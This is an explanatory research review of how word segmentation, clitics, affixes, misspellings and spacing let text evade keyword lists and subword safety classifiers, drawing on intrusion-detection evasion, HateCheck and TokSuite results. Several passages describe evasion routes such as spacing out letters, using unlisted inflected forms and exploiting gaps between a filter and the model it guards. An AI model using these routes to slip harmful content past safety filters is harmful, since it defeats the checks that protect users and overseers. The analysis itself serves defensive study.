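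The thought experiments don't rule out that a mismatch contributes to evasion. Badly divided words may be harder for a filter to learn from, which would leave it further behind its reader. But the mismatch would then matter only through premise 5, like anything else that holds the filter back.

### How a filter falls behind its reader

Developers often build in such a difference to save money. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for example, a lightweight guard model assesses each query before the protected model receives it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that a filter should be cheaper to run than the model, since otherwise the filter could be used in its place.

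Ball and colleagues also prove that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, some language models have harmful prompts that cannot be told from innocent ones by any filter much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that someone can write quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but the filter does not. The proof does not involve words or morphemes. It shows only that such models exist, and they acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways, so it does not measure how often ordinary filters fail.

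*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) found that the estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as filters received more computing power. But the rate always levelled off above zero, so the filters probably lacked something besides computing power.

A filter may also lack context. If one member writes "Did you bring the muffins?" and another answers "Yes, twelve", a filter that checks each message separately cannot tell what the answer refers to. Cunningham and colleagues compared a filter that read a model's replies together with the prompts against an older pair of filters, one for prompts and one for replies. The newer filter had less than half as many serious failures per attempt. The counts were small, at 2 and 13, and the newer filter also used a larger model to check the replies, so context may not explain all of the improvement. Still, both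 changes brought the filter closer to the reader's ability to interpret a message, without changing how the filter divided words.

### Monitors and recipients in network security

Network engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots. An intrusion detection system monitors the data packets sent to an organisation's computers and raises an alarm when they look like an attack. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that if the monitor interprets packets differently from the computer that receives them, an attacker can evade it. They trace these differences to three sources, each with a rough counterpart in text filters.

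The monitor's analysis may be *incomplete*. Senders can split a message into fragments, which the recipient reassembles. In a 1998 test, none of four commercial monitors reassembled the fragments correctly. A text filter that can't rejoin "muf fin" has the same defect, and in both cases a more careful programmer could fix it.

*Recipients may also differ from each other*. When two fragments overlap and disagree, some computers keep the one that arrived first and others don't. Even a thorough monitor can't determine which interpretation will apply without information about the recipient. Likewise, a spelling that baking enthusiasts recognise may mean nothing to a newcomer, so a filter can't determine its meaning from the letters alone.

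Finally, the monitor may be unable to determine *what reaches the recipient*, because some packets expire on the way. A filter that checks messages one at a time has a similar problem when it has no record of which earlier messages the reader has seen.

Computer scientists now call such disagreements parser differentials, after the parser, a program that works out the structure of its input. USENIX (2020), a computing association, published an interview that uses the term for different interpretations of one message. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023) notes that each program may look free of bugs when examined separately. The same holds for filters and readers. A study of how well a filter's tokens match morphemes can't reveal how the filter differs from its reader, because it examines only the filter.

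One of the remedies Handley and colleagues considered was to run the monitor on each receiving computer, where it would have direct information about how that computer handles packets. The drawback is that the organisation could no longer monitor a whole site from a few points. Activation probes are similar in that they take their information from inside the reader.

The monitor could instead follow every possible interpretation at once, but the number of interpretations grows too quickly. In the paper's example, each letter of a four-letter word has two possible values, which gives 2⁴ = 16 candidates, including "root", "nice" and "rice". A text filter that tried every plausible correction of every odd spelling would face the same growth.

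Their preferred remedy was a *normalizer*, a device that rewrites incoming traffic to remove ambiguities before it reaches either the monitor or the recipient. On the forum, a normalizer would change "mufin" to "muffin" in the post itself, so that the filter and the members read the same text. If it corrected only the filter's copy, they would still read different versions. Rewriting can also cause problems for innocent users. One network normalization breaks a common diagnostic tool, and a spelling normalizer would change the name of a member whose surname was Mufin.

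The monitor also cannot simply raise an alarm at anything unusual. Such an alarm would show only that an attack might be under way, because harmless traffic is often strange too. *Broken-Token* (2025), which is unrelated to *Broken Tokens?*, proposes this kind of alarm for language models. Tokenizers usually divide disguised text into many short tokens, so a low average number of characters per token is a warning sign. Here the tokenizer's poor handling of strange strings helps the defender. But the method could raise false alarms on ordinary text in languages that the tokenizer divides finely, such as Turkish.

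The comparison is limited because network protocols have written specifications and natural languages do not. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* explains that, even for formal grammars, only the simpler classes allow a general procedure for deciding whether two grammars describe the same language. A trained filter and its reader have no written grammars to compare, so researchers have to look for disagreements between them by testing them on examples.

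### What evidence would decide each premise

All six premises are at least partly empirical, although premise 1 also depends on what one is willing to call simple.

| Premise | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|
| 1. No simple rule for words | A search for one criterion that linguists would accept in every language |
| 2. Fixed rules | Inspection of the program that divides the text |
| 3. Verdicts depend on units | The filter's verdicts on one string divided in two ways |
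| 4. Units change, meaning stays | Readers' accounts of the original and the changed text |
| 5. The reader copes, the filter fails | Readers' accounts and the filter's verdicts on the same pairs of texts, at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| 6. Morphemes stay the same | A morphological analyser's output before and after each kind of change |

Evidence for premise 5 would show that evasion happens, but not why. To test whether tokens are responsible, an experimenter could build four filters, pairing each of two tokenizers with each of two amounts of training on altered text. One tokenizer would match morphemes better than the other. If that match matters in itself, the better-matched tokenizer should reduce evasion at both levels of training. If its benefit disappears with more training, the mismatch mattered only because the filter was undertrained on altered text. Both tokenizers would have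 to make the same number of cuts, for the reason the Amharic experiment showed.

The experimenter could also keep the filter fixed and change the reader. If the argument depends on premise 5, a more capable reader should make the same filter easier to evade, because the writer can alter the text further and still be understood. *Broken Tokens?* found that more capable models were better at reading oddly divided text. A company that upgraded its language model but kept its old filter might therefore see evasion increase.

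## Filters that match listed words

Clitics and affixes affect listed-word filters most directly, because a single ending can prevent a match. Word lists are an old technique, but developers still used them in 2025 and 2026. Discord offers keyword rules to its communities, the guard for the Polish PLLuM models includes a keyword engine, and O'Brien and colleagues used a list to choose which training documents a classifier would examine. Two of the four training-data filters that *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* audits are word lists. AI experts interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) criticised the keyword lists that large technology companies use.

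A program can compare text with a list in three main ways. *Exact matching* flags a word only if it is identical to a listed word. *Substring matching* flags any text that contains a listed string, even inside a longer word. *Base-form matching* reduces each word to its dictionary form and then looks for an exact match.

### Nine Turkish words

Much of the difference between these methods does not show in English, because an English noun has so few forms. It is easier to see in Turkish. Suppose a Turkish forum bans the noun *kitap* ("book"). Its filter should flag five forms of the noun and pass four other words that resemble it.

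| Word | Meaning | Should flag? | Exact "kitap" | Contains "kitap" | Contains "kitap" or "kitab" | Base form *kitap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitap | book | yes | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| kitaplar | books | yes | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| kitabı | the book (as object) | yes | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| kitabımda | in my book | yes | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| kitaplarımızdan | from our books | yes | pass | flag | flag | flag |
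| kitapçı | bookseller | no | pass | flag | flag | pass |
| kitaplık | bookcase | no | pass | flag | flag | pass |
| kitabe | inscription | no | pass | pass | flag | pass |
| kitabevi | bookshop | no | pass | pass | flag | pass |
| **Recall** | | | 1/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| **Precision** | | | 1/1 | 3/5 | 5/9 | 5/5 |

Recall here is the share of the five forbidden forms that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged words that are forbidden. Exact matching raises no false alarms but misses four of the five forms. Matching the substring "kitap" catches two more forms but raises two false alarms. With "kitab" also on the list, the filter catches all five forms but also flags every word it should allow.

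The second string is necessary because many Turkish nouns that end in *p* change it to *b*, in both speech and spelling, before a suffix that begins with a vowel. With the object ending *-ı*, *kitap* becomes *kitabı*. The plural *-lar* begins with a consonant, so the *p* stays in *kitaplar* and in longer forms such as *kitaplarımızdan*. A filter that looks for "kitap" would therefore catch "my books" (*kitaplarım*) and miss "my book" (*kitabım*). English has a few nouns like this, such as "loaf", whose plural "loaves" does not contain the string "loaf".

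A list's author can't simply add a second spelling for every noun ending in *p*, because some keep the *p* when they take a suffix, as *top* ("ball") does in *topu*. Listing every form by hand is possible but tedious. A Turkish noun can be singular or plural, have any of six possessors or none, and take any of six cases, which makes 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations before any further suffixes, though some have the same spelling.

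The perfect score for base-form matching assumes an analyser that makes no errors. It also depends on what counts as a base form. *Kitapçı*, *kitaplık* and *kitabevi* all contain the morpheme *kitap*. The first two add a suffix that makes a new noun, and the third is a compound with *ev* ("house"). The base-form matcher passes all three only because a dictionary lists them as separate words. A filter that flagged every word containing the morpheme would flag eight of the nine words and have a precision of 5/8. A moderator who also wanted to block talk of bookshops might prefer that filter, so someone still has to decide which words the ban covers, even after the morphemes are found.

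The fractions count each word once, but members of a real forum would use some of the words far more often than others. If they rarely mention inscriptions, a false alarm on *kitabe* hardly matters.

### Clitics in Arabic and Hebrew

All nine Turkish words begin with the same four letters, so Discord's rule for keywords that begin a word would give the same results as its "anywhere" rule. The word-beginning rule fails in Arabic and Hebrew, where clitics also come before the host. *Morphological Constraints for Phrase Pivot Statistical Machine Translation* (El Kholy and Habash, 2016) lists conjunctions, prepositions, the definite article and pronouns among the clitics that both languages attach to a neighbouring word. Nearly all of these are separate words in English.

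The Turkish *kitap* comes from the Arabic word for "book", *kitāb*. Everyday Arabic spelling leaves out short vowels, so *kitāb* is written with letters that correspond to *ktab*. The Hebrew word for "book" is written with the letters *spr*.

| Language | As written | Divided | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | wktabhm | w·ktab·hm | and their book |
| Arabic | lktabhm | l·ktab·hm | for their book |
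| Hebrew | hspr | h·spr | the book |
| Hebrew | wbspr | w·b·spr | and in a book |

An exact match on *ktab* or *spr* misses all four, although an English list containing "book" would catch every translation. These are the normal spellings, so the filter misses them even when nobody is trying to evade it. Substring matching catches all four but has the same drawbacks as in Turkish. *Spr* also occurs in *sprd*, the Hebrew for "Spain". The Arabic plural "books" is *ktb*, without the long vowel, so a search for *ktab* misses it.

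*Clitic segmentation* lets a filter keep exact matching. A program divides each written word into a host and its clitics, and the filter compares the pieces with the list. *Wktabhm* becomes *w*, *ktab* and *hm*, and the middle piece matches. The program can't cut off every initial *w*, because the *w* of *wld* ("boy") belongs to the noun. It has to choose among the possible analyses of the whole word, usually using the rest of the sentence. According to El Kholy and Habash, an Arabic word has about twelve analyses on average. In Hebrew, *mspr* can be the single word "number" or *m·spr*, "from a book", so whether a filter should flag it depends on the context.

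The list also has to fit the segmentation scheme. A standard scheme for Arabic, which El Kholy and Habash used to prepare text for translation, separates every clitic except the definite article. "The book" therefore stays one unit, *alktab*, and a filter using this scheme would need both *ktab* and *alktab* on its list. Segmentation alone also doesn't match the plural *ktb* to the singular, because the plural changes the host itself, so the filter needs base forms to match the two.

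Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues (2020) report in *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* that segmentation greatly improves word matching. They report that segmentation is nearly 99% accurate for the standard written language but only 91–95% accurate for dialects, in which people write most Arabic tweets. Before training their own classifiers, they separated words that people often join by mistake, such as *ya* ("O"), a particle used to address someone, and the noun after it.

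A cruder alternative is to list the forms by hand. Husain (2020), in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, did this for animal names, which often appeared as insults in the tweets under study. The list reached 335 entries because an animal can have singular, dual and plural forms, separate forms for males and females, and a different name in each dialect. "Cat", for example, is *qetta* in the standard language, *bisse* in Levantine Arabic and *bazzuna* in Iraqi Arabic. Husain's program replaced every entry with the Arabic word for "animal" so that a classifier would treat them all alike. Like base-form matching, this merges the different forms of a name, but it also merges the names of different animals.

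Differences between dialects also cause false alarms. Husain notes that *afiah* means "health" in several dialects but "fire" in Moroccan Arabic, so a list written for Morocco could block messages from Egypt that wish someone good health. Husain also reports an earlier test of Arabic lists of obscene words on 100 tweets and 1,000 replies to them. The best list reached an F1 score of only 60%. The score does not show how many errors came from unlisted forms of listed words and how many from obscenities missing from the lists altogether.

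### The Scunthorpe problem

Programmers call the false alarms of substring matching the *Scunthorpe problem*, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 a filter at the internet provider AOL stopped residents from entering the town's name when they tried to open accounts. The obscenity is not a morpheme of "Scunthorpe", just as "muffin" is not a morpheme of "ragamuffin".

A moderator who switches from exact to substring matching misses fewer listed words but gets more false alarms. Short strings cause the most false alarms because they turn up by chance in many longer words. The tradeoff is also worse in languages with many word forms, where exact matching misses so much that moderators have more reason to switch.

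Exceptions can help, at least with a single place name, but each exception is itself a listed word that the program has to match. If the Turkish forum exempts *kitapçı* by exact matching, the filter will still flag *kitapçılar* ("booksellers") and *kitapçıda* ("at the bookseller's"). If it exempts anything that contains "kitapçı", those two words pass, but so does any forbidden text that somebody joins to the exempt string. Base-form matching avoids most of this, because a dictionary lists *kitapçı* and *kitap* ("book") as separate words.

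No kind of matching, even one that reduces every word to its base form, removes the false alarms that arise when a listed word is present but the writer means no harm. Mubarak and colleagues found such false alarms in tweets that quoted an insult to condemn it. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two annotators read 500 sentences and judged that 88.5% of the content flagged by training-data filters should stay. This figure isn't a false-alarm rate for word lists in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two of the four filters were classifiers.

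### What moderation researchers report

Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 people who built language tools or harmful-content detectors for languages with little training data. Six specialised in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of north-west Africa) and three in Quechua, a language of the Andes. The other two worked for companies that supply moderation tools for Indian languages. Most of the 22 were academics, but some were staff at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok or founders of local start-ups.

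Many of their complaints concerned agglutinative words. One Tamil researcher said that a root can have thousands of inflected forms, so tools that reduce words to roots make more errors in Tamil than in English. One such tool reduced a word for a body part, common in sexual harassment, to a root that means "sprout". The detector then missed the word, which a plain list of full words could have caught.

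According to a Quechua linguist, tokenizers that rely on frequency often split Quechua words in the wrong places. For example, *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima-* ("speak"), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis), but these tokenizers often cut such words at other points. The linguist said that a tokenizer based on Quechua grammar had significantly improved results. The controlled experiments in Amharic and Tagalog are a reason for caution about crediting the grammar, because such a gain can come partly from cutting words more finely or more consistently.

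Swahili researchers raised the problem of joined hashtags. A hashtag can't contain spaces, so people run words together, often from two languages. Kenyan protesters used #TupataneTuesday, which combines Swahili *tu·pat·ane* ("let's meet each other") with English "Tuesday". To analyse it, a program has to find the join, recognise that the two halves are in different languages and apply Swahili grammar to the first. The researchers said language-identification tools often fail at the second step.

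People may also spell words strangely out of enthusiasm. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", and people stretch both into *aammaa*. A program that restores standard spelling has to choose between the two words, and one of the Tamil researchers said that it often chooses the wrong one.

These are experts' accounts of their own work, so they are good evidence that such failures happen but not of how often. Shahid and colleagues also attribute much of the trouble to money and access to data. Several interviewees said that companies invest little in languages that bring them little revenue, and handling morphemes more carefully would not change that.

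### Missing and added spaces

Researchers have measured the effect of moving word boundaries mainly on trained classifiers rather than word lists. The effect on a word list follows from its matching rule, but a classifier could in principle cope with both missing and added spaces.

The standard tests come from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability of a hate speech detector. One group has 141 sentences that lack a space between two words, as in "muffinsfor everyone". Another has 173 sentences with spaces between the letters of a word, as in "m u f f i n". All the sentences in both groups are hateful, so a detector's accuracy on them is the share it catches.

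Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers built on Google's BERT, which they had trained on different sets of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) later asked three general language models whether each text in a slightly larger version of the collection was hate speech. The table shows the percentage that each system caught, with the three newer models last.

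| System | Missing space | Added spaces |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first set of tweets | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| BERT, second set of tweets | 51.1 | 37.6 |
| Perspective | 80.1 | 74.0 |
| SiftNinja | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 83.7 | 75.2 |

Added spaces reduced detection more than missing ones in every system except SiftNinja. This is probably because joining two words keeps their letters in sequence, while spacing out a word separates all of its letters. SiftNinja caught only 9.0% of all the hateful texts, so its low figures have little to do with word boundaries. The first BERT classifier caught 75.5% of those texts, which suggests that added spaces made it much less effective.

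Llama-3 looks nearly immune partly because it flags too much. It wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Mistral missed 30% of the sentences with a missing space and 33% of those with added spaces, but it also missed 22–25% of several kinds of hateful sentence with normal spelling.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages and applied them to a multilingual classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The classifier caught between 71.6% (Polish) and 95.0% (Portuguese) of the sentences with a missing space, and between 58.0% (Polish) and 89.7% (Hindi) of those with added spaces. In Hindi, it also flagged 60% of positive statements about the same groups of people, which makes the 89.7% less impressive. Undoing disguised spellings before classification can help. In *Baszta*,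 Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report that, for a small Polish classifier, this step cut the number of changed verdicts by two-thirds and recovered 6.9 points of its average F1 score on altered text.

Larger models do much better overall. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four recent Chinese language models on the English collection in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and acceptable texts, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. A model can't reach such a score by flagging everything. But the two boundary groups contain only 314 of the 2,563 hateful texts, so a model could score this high overall and still do poorly on either group.

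The languages with the most complicated word boundaries are tested least. The multilingual version has no missing-space test for Arabic, and it doesn't cover Turkish or Hebrew. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a similar collection for South-East Asia. To simplify translation, it leaves out spelling variations for most languages, including Tamil and Tagalog, which have many affixes. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a test that removes them would make little sense.

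### Innocent misses and deliberate evasion

Writers can make the same change to a word boundary innocently or deliberately. Röttger and colleagues included missing spaces in HateCheck partly because they resemble hashtags, and they note that misspellings can also come from people trying to avoid detection. A HateCheck score measures whether a system handles the altered form, regardless of why the writer used it.

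An altered sentence evades a filter only if the filter would have flagged the plain version, so a tester has to compare both versions of each sentence. Wang and Song did this for one of their models, Hy4, and found that its errors on the two versions were correlated (0.55, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched). When Hy4 missed an altered sentence, it had often missed the plain one too. In those cases the alteration made no difference, and better handling of spaces would not have helped.

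With word lists, accidental misses are harder to tell from deliberate evasion, because an evader can use an ordinary form of the word. On a forum that bans only the exact form "kitap", a member can replace *kitap okuyorum* ("I'm reading a book") with *kitabı okuyorum* ("I'm reading the book"). The meaning changes slightly, but the banned topic gets through in a sentence anyone might write. Matching base forms would catch it, along with the posts of people who had never heard of the ban. Evaders would then have to use misspellings or stray spaces, which readers may notice and moderators can look for.

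People could also evade the filter by choosing another word. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred with an ordinary word for "spots" around Kenya's 2007 election, and that by 2022 they were using a phrase from a popular song. An analyser would have found every morpheme of that phrase, but the filter would still have passed it until somebody added it to the list.

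## Classifiers that read subword tokens

A trained classifier can flag a word that isn't on any blocklist, even if its tokenizer has no single token for that word. If the tokenizer splits "muffin" into muf·fin, the classifier receives two numbers and must combine them to represent the word's meaning, which neither carries alone. Language models do this well when the word is spelled correctly, but less well when somebody has changed its letters. Many safety classifiers are also much smaller than the models that researchers have tested.

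### How a model rebuilds a word

Most language models and subword classifiers are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. The first step, called attention, adds information from other tokens to each vector (in chatbots, only from earlier tokens). In the second step, a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately.

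When a tokenizer splits "muffin" into muf·fin, the vector for "fin" at first contains nothing about "muf" and could just as well refer to a fish's fin. Attention in the early layers adds information from "muf", and the feed-forward networks turn the combination into something close to a vector for "muffin". The rebuilt word appears at the last token because that is the first position where the model has all the pieces. Researchers call this process *detokenization*.

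Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how often it works, mainly in a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole and split them at random into two to five tokens, such as ca·ts. At each layer, they checked whether the last token's vector was closer to the vocabulary's vector for the whole word than to any other in the vocabulary. They repeated the test with words they had misspelled by swapping two letters, deleting one or adding one.

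Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vector of their own in the vocabulary, so the researchers tested them differently. They inserted the vector for a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and counted how often it wrote the right word.

| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, random cut | over 80% | 93.2% |
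| Misspelling | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that the tokenizer always splits | 64% | 77.4% |

A misspelling such as "mufin" can change both the letters and the token boundaries, and the first two rows help to separate these effects. Moving the boundaries alone hid fewer than 7% of words from this test, while misspelling hid about a third, so most of the effect probably came from the changed letters. The test may underestimate what the model understands, since a model could understand a misspelled word without ever producing a vector that closely matches the one for the correct spelling.

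The model does more than recognise familiar sequences of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling tokens between real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple program could tell real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy using the last token's vector, but with only 61% accuracy using the second-to-last token's vector, although the tokens up to that point occur together just as often. The difference seems to depend on the word being complete.

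Rebuilding the word also affects the model's answers. The model named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was one token and 88% when it was split in two. When the researchers deleted the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of updates at random reduced it only to 74%.

A model can reconstruct a word from some splits much better than from others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) measured how closely the last piece's vector, near the model's final layer, matched the one the model produces for the whole word, with 1 as a perfect match. "Poor" scored 0.91 when split into po·or, but "error" scored only 0.48 when split into err·or, though both end in the same token. When the researchers took the second layer's attention output for po·or and inserted it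 while the model was processing err·or, the model built "poor" instead of "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this one replacement closed 53% of the gap between the successful and the failed word.

The two teams disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward networks retrieve words from a kind of internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter gradually raised and lowered the output of one such network and found that the match improved and worsened smoothly, with no point at which a word suddenly appeared. They take this as evidence against a dictionary lookup.

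Their most interesting example involving morphemes is "advanced". When they split it into ad·vanced, the model predicted almost the same next words as it did for the whole word, such as "technology". When they split it into advance·d, which separates the verb from its past-tense ending, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word ("draft", "diet"). The split a linguist would choose therefore failed, while the other worked. This is only one word, and they did not compare morphological splits with others in general. But a one-letter ending can begin so many other words that it may be a poor clue, even when it is a real morpheme.

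Most of this evidence is from English. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that in several languages, from English to Gujarati, models tend to assemble the first parts of a word before the whole. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that further training improved the assembly of words in Arabic and German but made it worse in Chinese. Models therefore have to learn to assemble words, and they don't learn to do it equally well in every language.

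### Correct spelling, unusual tokens

A model that can rebuild words from arbitrary pieces should also cope with whole texts that are split unusually, and the tests in *Broken Tokens?* showed that models mostly do. However, the averages from those tests combine two kinds of task. In multiple-choice tasks, the model has to name the right option straight away, much as a classifier has to give a score. In the rest, it writes an answer in its own words, which is less like what a filter does.

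| Model | Performance kept, multiple choice | Performance kept, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 71.2% | 75.4% |

All three did somewhat worse on multiple choice. The suggested reason is that a model writing a longer answer can soon draw on its own words, which are tokenized normally. A classifier doesn't get that help, so the multiple-choice scores are the better guide to how it would perform.

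The same researchers asked Llama-3.1 to repeat single words written in unusual tokens and correct any typos, and it succeeded 92.0% of the time. They also showed it a misspelled word next to the correct word written in unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, little better than chance. So the model can usually identify the word but seems to treat the unusual tokens as a typo.

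The base version of Llama-3.1, which was not trained to follow instructions, did nearly as well at repeating words (90.8%). But base models wrote gibberish when asked to continue a text in unusual tokens, perhaps because they processed the tokens as errors and imitated them. This weakness may matter little for a classifier built on a base model, since a classifier only has to understand a text, not continue it.

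Results are worse outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. On average, Llama-3.1 lost 23.8% of its performance, Qwen3 11.4% and Gemma 3 9.9%. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into small pieces. Most of the gap remained in a test where the unusual tokenization had nearly as many tokens as the normal one, so longer input does not explain the losses.

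The 27 languages do not include Tamil, Bengali and seven others whose words Qwen's tokenizer already splits almost into single characters, which leaves little room to split them further. The study also does not separate the effect of fine splitting from that of having less training data. The two usually occur together, and either could make a model fragile.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

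Those experiments changed the tokens without changing the text, which an ordinary writer can't do. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues changed the text itself, as a writer would, and gave the changed text to models that differed only in their tokenizers.

They trained 14 models, each with about one billion parameters plus its table of token vectors. All had the same design and trained on documents in the same order. If two vocabularies shared a token, it started with the same vector in both models. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The tokenizers included those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, BLOOM and the byte-level ByT5.

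The test has 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in each of the five languages, plus smaller sets on mathematics and science. Native speakers wrote altered versions of the questions, for a total of nearly 5,000 items. If a model answers a share A of the plain questions correctly and a share A′ of the altered ones, its relative loss is

(A − A′) / A.

A model that answers 95% of the plain questions and 68.4% of the altered ones has a loss of 0.28. A negative loss means the model did better on the altered questions. The table gives the mean loss over all 14 models and the loss of the model that reads bytes.

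| Change to the text | Mean loss | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| English contractions | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Italian contractions | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Turkish inflections | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Turkish derivations | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Noise, English | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Unicode styling | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Inflections are forms of one word, like "muffins", while derivations are new words made from existing ones, like the Turkish for "bookseller". Noise covers typing errors, missing spaces and scanning errors. Unicode styling replaces ordinary letters with decorative ones, such as circled letters.

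Clitics and affixes did little harm to the models' performance in Italian and Turkish. Decorative letters did far more harm, although people can still read most text written in them easily. XGLM lost only 0.11 on decorative letters because its tokenizer converts most of them to ordinary ones before splitting the text.

Spaces had the same effect as in the hate speech tests. Removing spaces from English questions lowered scores by 0.17 on average, while putting them between the letters of words lowered scores by 0.64. The byte-level model's score fell by 0.69 on spaced-out words, so reading single bytes did not protect it.

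### What goes wrong with "Google's"

Token boundaries alone do not explain the loss on English contractions. ByT5 has no subword boundaries, and it still lost 0.30, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2's tokenizer and 0.20 for BLOOM's. Contractions are still the best support for the idea that clitics reveal a weakness in token-based systems, because they are the only case where a clitic caused a serious loss.

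Altıntaş and colleagues also recorded how most of the tokenizers divide "Google's", a contraction of "Google is". Seven of them, including GPT-2's and BLOOM's, produce Google·'s, with the boundary where a linguist would put it. The models with those seven tokenizers had losses from 0.20 to 0.36 (Tekken), the full range for all 14. XGLM and mBERT, which also separate the apostrophe from the "s", both lost 0.26, slightly less than average. The position of the cut is probably not the main problem, since models that cut in the same place had very different losses.

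A more likely explanation is that "'s" can be either "is" or the possessive. One of the plain questions consists of the sentence "I work at Google" followed by "Google is", with "company", "person", "city" and "fruit" as the possible endings. If the question ends with "Google's" instead, a model may treat the "'s" as possessive and predict something that Google owns. The two clitics are spelled the same, so no tokenizer can distinguish them, even one that finds every morpheme boundary.

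This would explain why every tokenizer did badly. It also fits the small loss in Italian, where one of the changes replaces *dell'Italia* with *d'Italia*, which also means "of Italy".

Model size made little difference to the loss on English morphology. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the same tokenizer, and the losses were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. This category also includes compounds and inflections, but its average is close enough to that of contractions to suggest that contractions dominate it. In 20 models from other developers, most trained on far more data, the average loss was still 0.24, while the loss from English noise was only 0.06. More training seems to help a model read misspellings, but it can't resolve an "'s" that the text leaves ambiguous.

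None of this proves the explanation, because no one tested the two readings separately. A test could compare "Google's" with contractions that have only one reading, such as "they're". Another possible explanation is that quiz questions in the training data rarely end in a contraction, so the form was unusual for the models whatever it meant.

Either explanation is reassuring about filters. The quiz question stops straight after the clitic, but a filter usually has the rest of the sentence, and in "the muffin's burnt" the next word shows that the clitic isn't possessive. The ambiguity hardly matters on the baking forum, since both "the muffin is" and "belonging to the muffin" are about muffins.

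### Misspellings in Turkish

Token boundaries seem to matter more when somebody misspells a Turkish word. The Turkish and Italian parts of the training data had the same number of tokens, so the two languages are easier to compare here than in most studies. These are the losses for three kinds of error:

| Error | Turkish, mean | Turkish, ByT5 | Italian, mean | Italian, ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
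| Spelling mistakes | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Hitting a neighbouring key | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Other typing errors | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

In Turkish, the byte-level model lost much less than average on all three. In Italian, it was slightly better on two and worse on one. This would be expected if subword tokens make errors more damaging in a language with long words. For example, when a space moves by one letter in *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), Llama-3.2's tokenizer divides the result into gü·ns·ay·ısı, but only two of ByT5's tokens change places.

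Robustness seems to come from dividing words consistently. It doesn't come from matching morphemes, since bytes match them badly. TokenMonster also did well on the Turkish errors, with losses of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.09, though its vocabulary comes entirely from English text and cuts Turkish words into an average of 4.3 tokens. It had the lowest average loss of all 14 tokenizers, 0.17, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is because it divides a given word the same way whatever its capitals or spacing. The Tagalog experiment with scrambled roots also pointed to consistency. But TokenMonster's model answered fewer of the plain questions correctly than any other, 76% against an average of 84%.

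Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. With 40 questions in a language, one answer changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, which is about the gap between ByT5 and GPT-2 on contractions. The researchers also chose questions that most of the models got right. Some of those right answers were probably luck, so almost any change to the wording would appear to lower accuracy.

Because every model received the same number of tokens, the amount of text varied, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. When the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, the average loss was still 0.24, so the difference in text probably didn't distort the results much.

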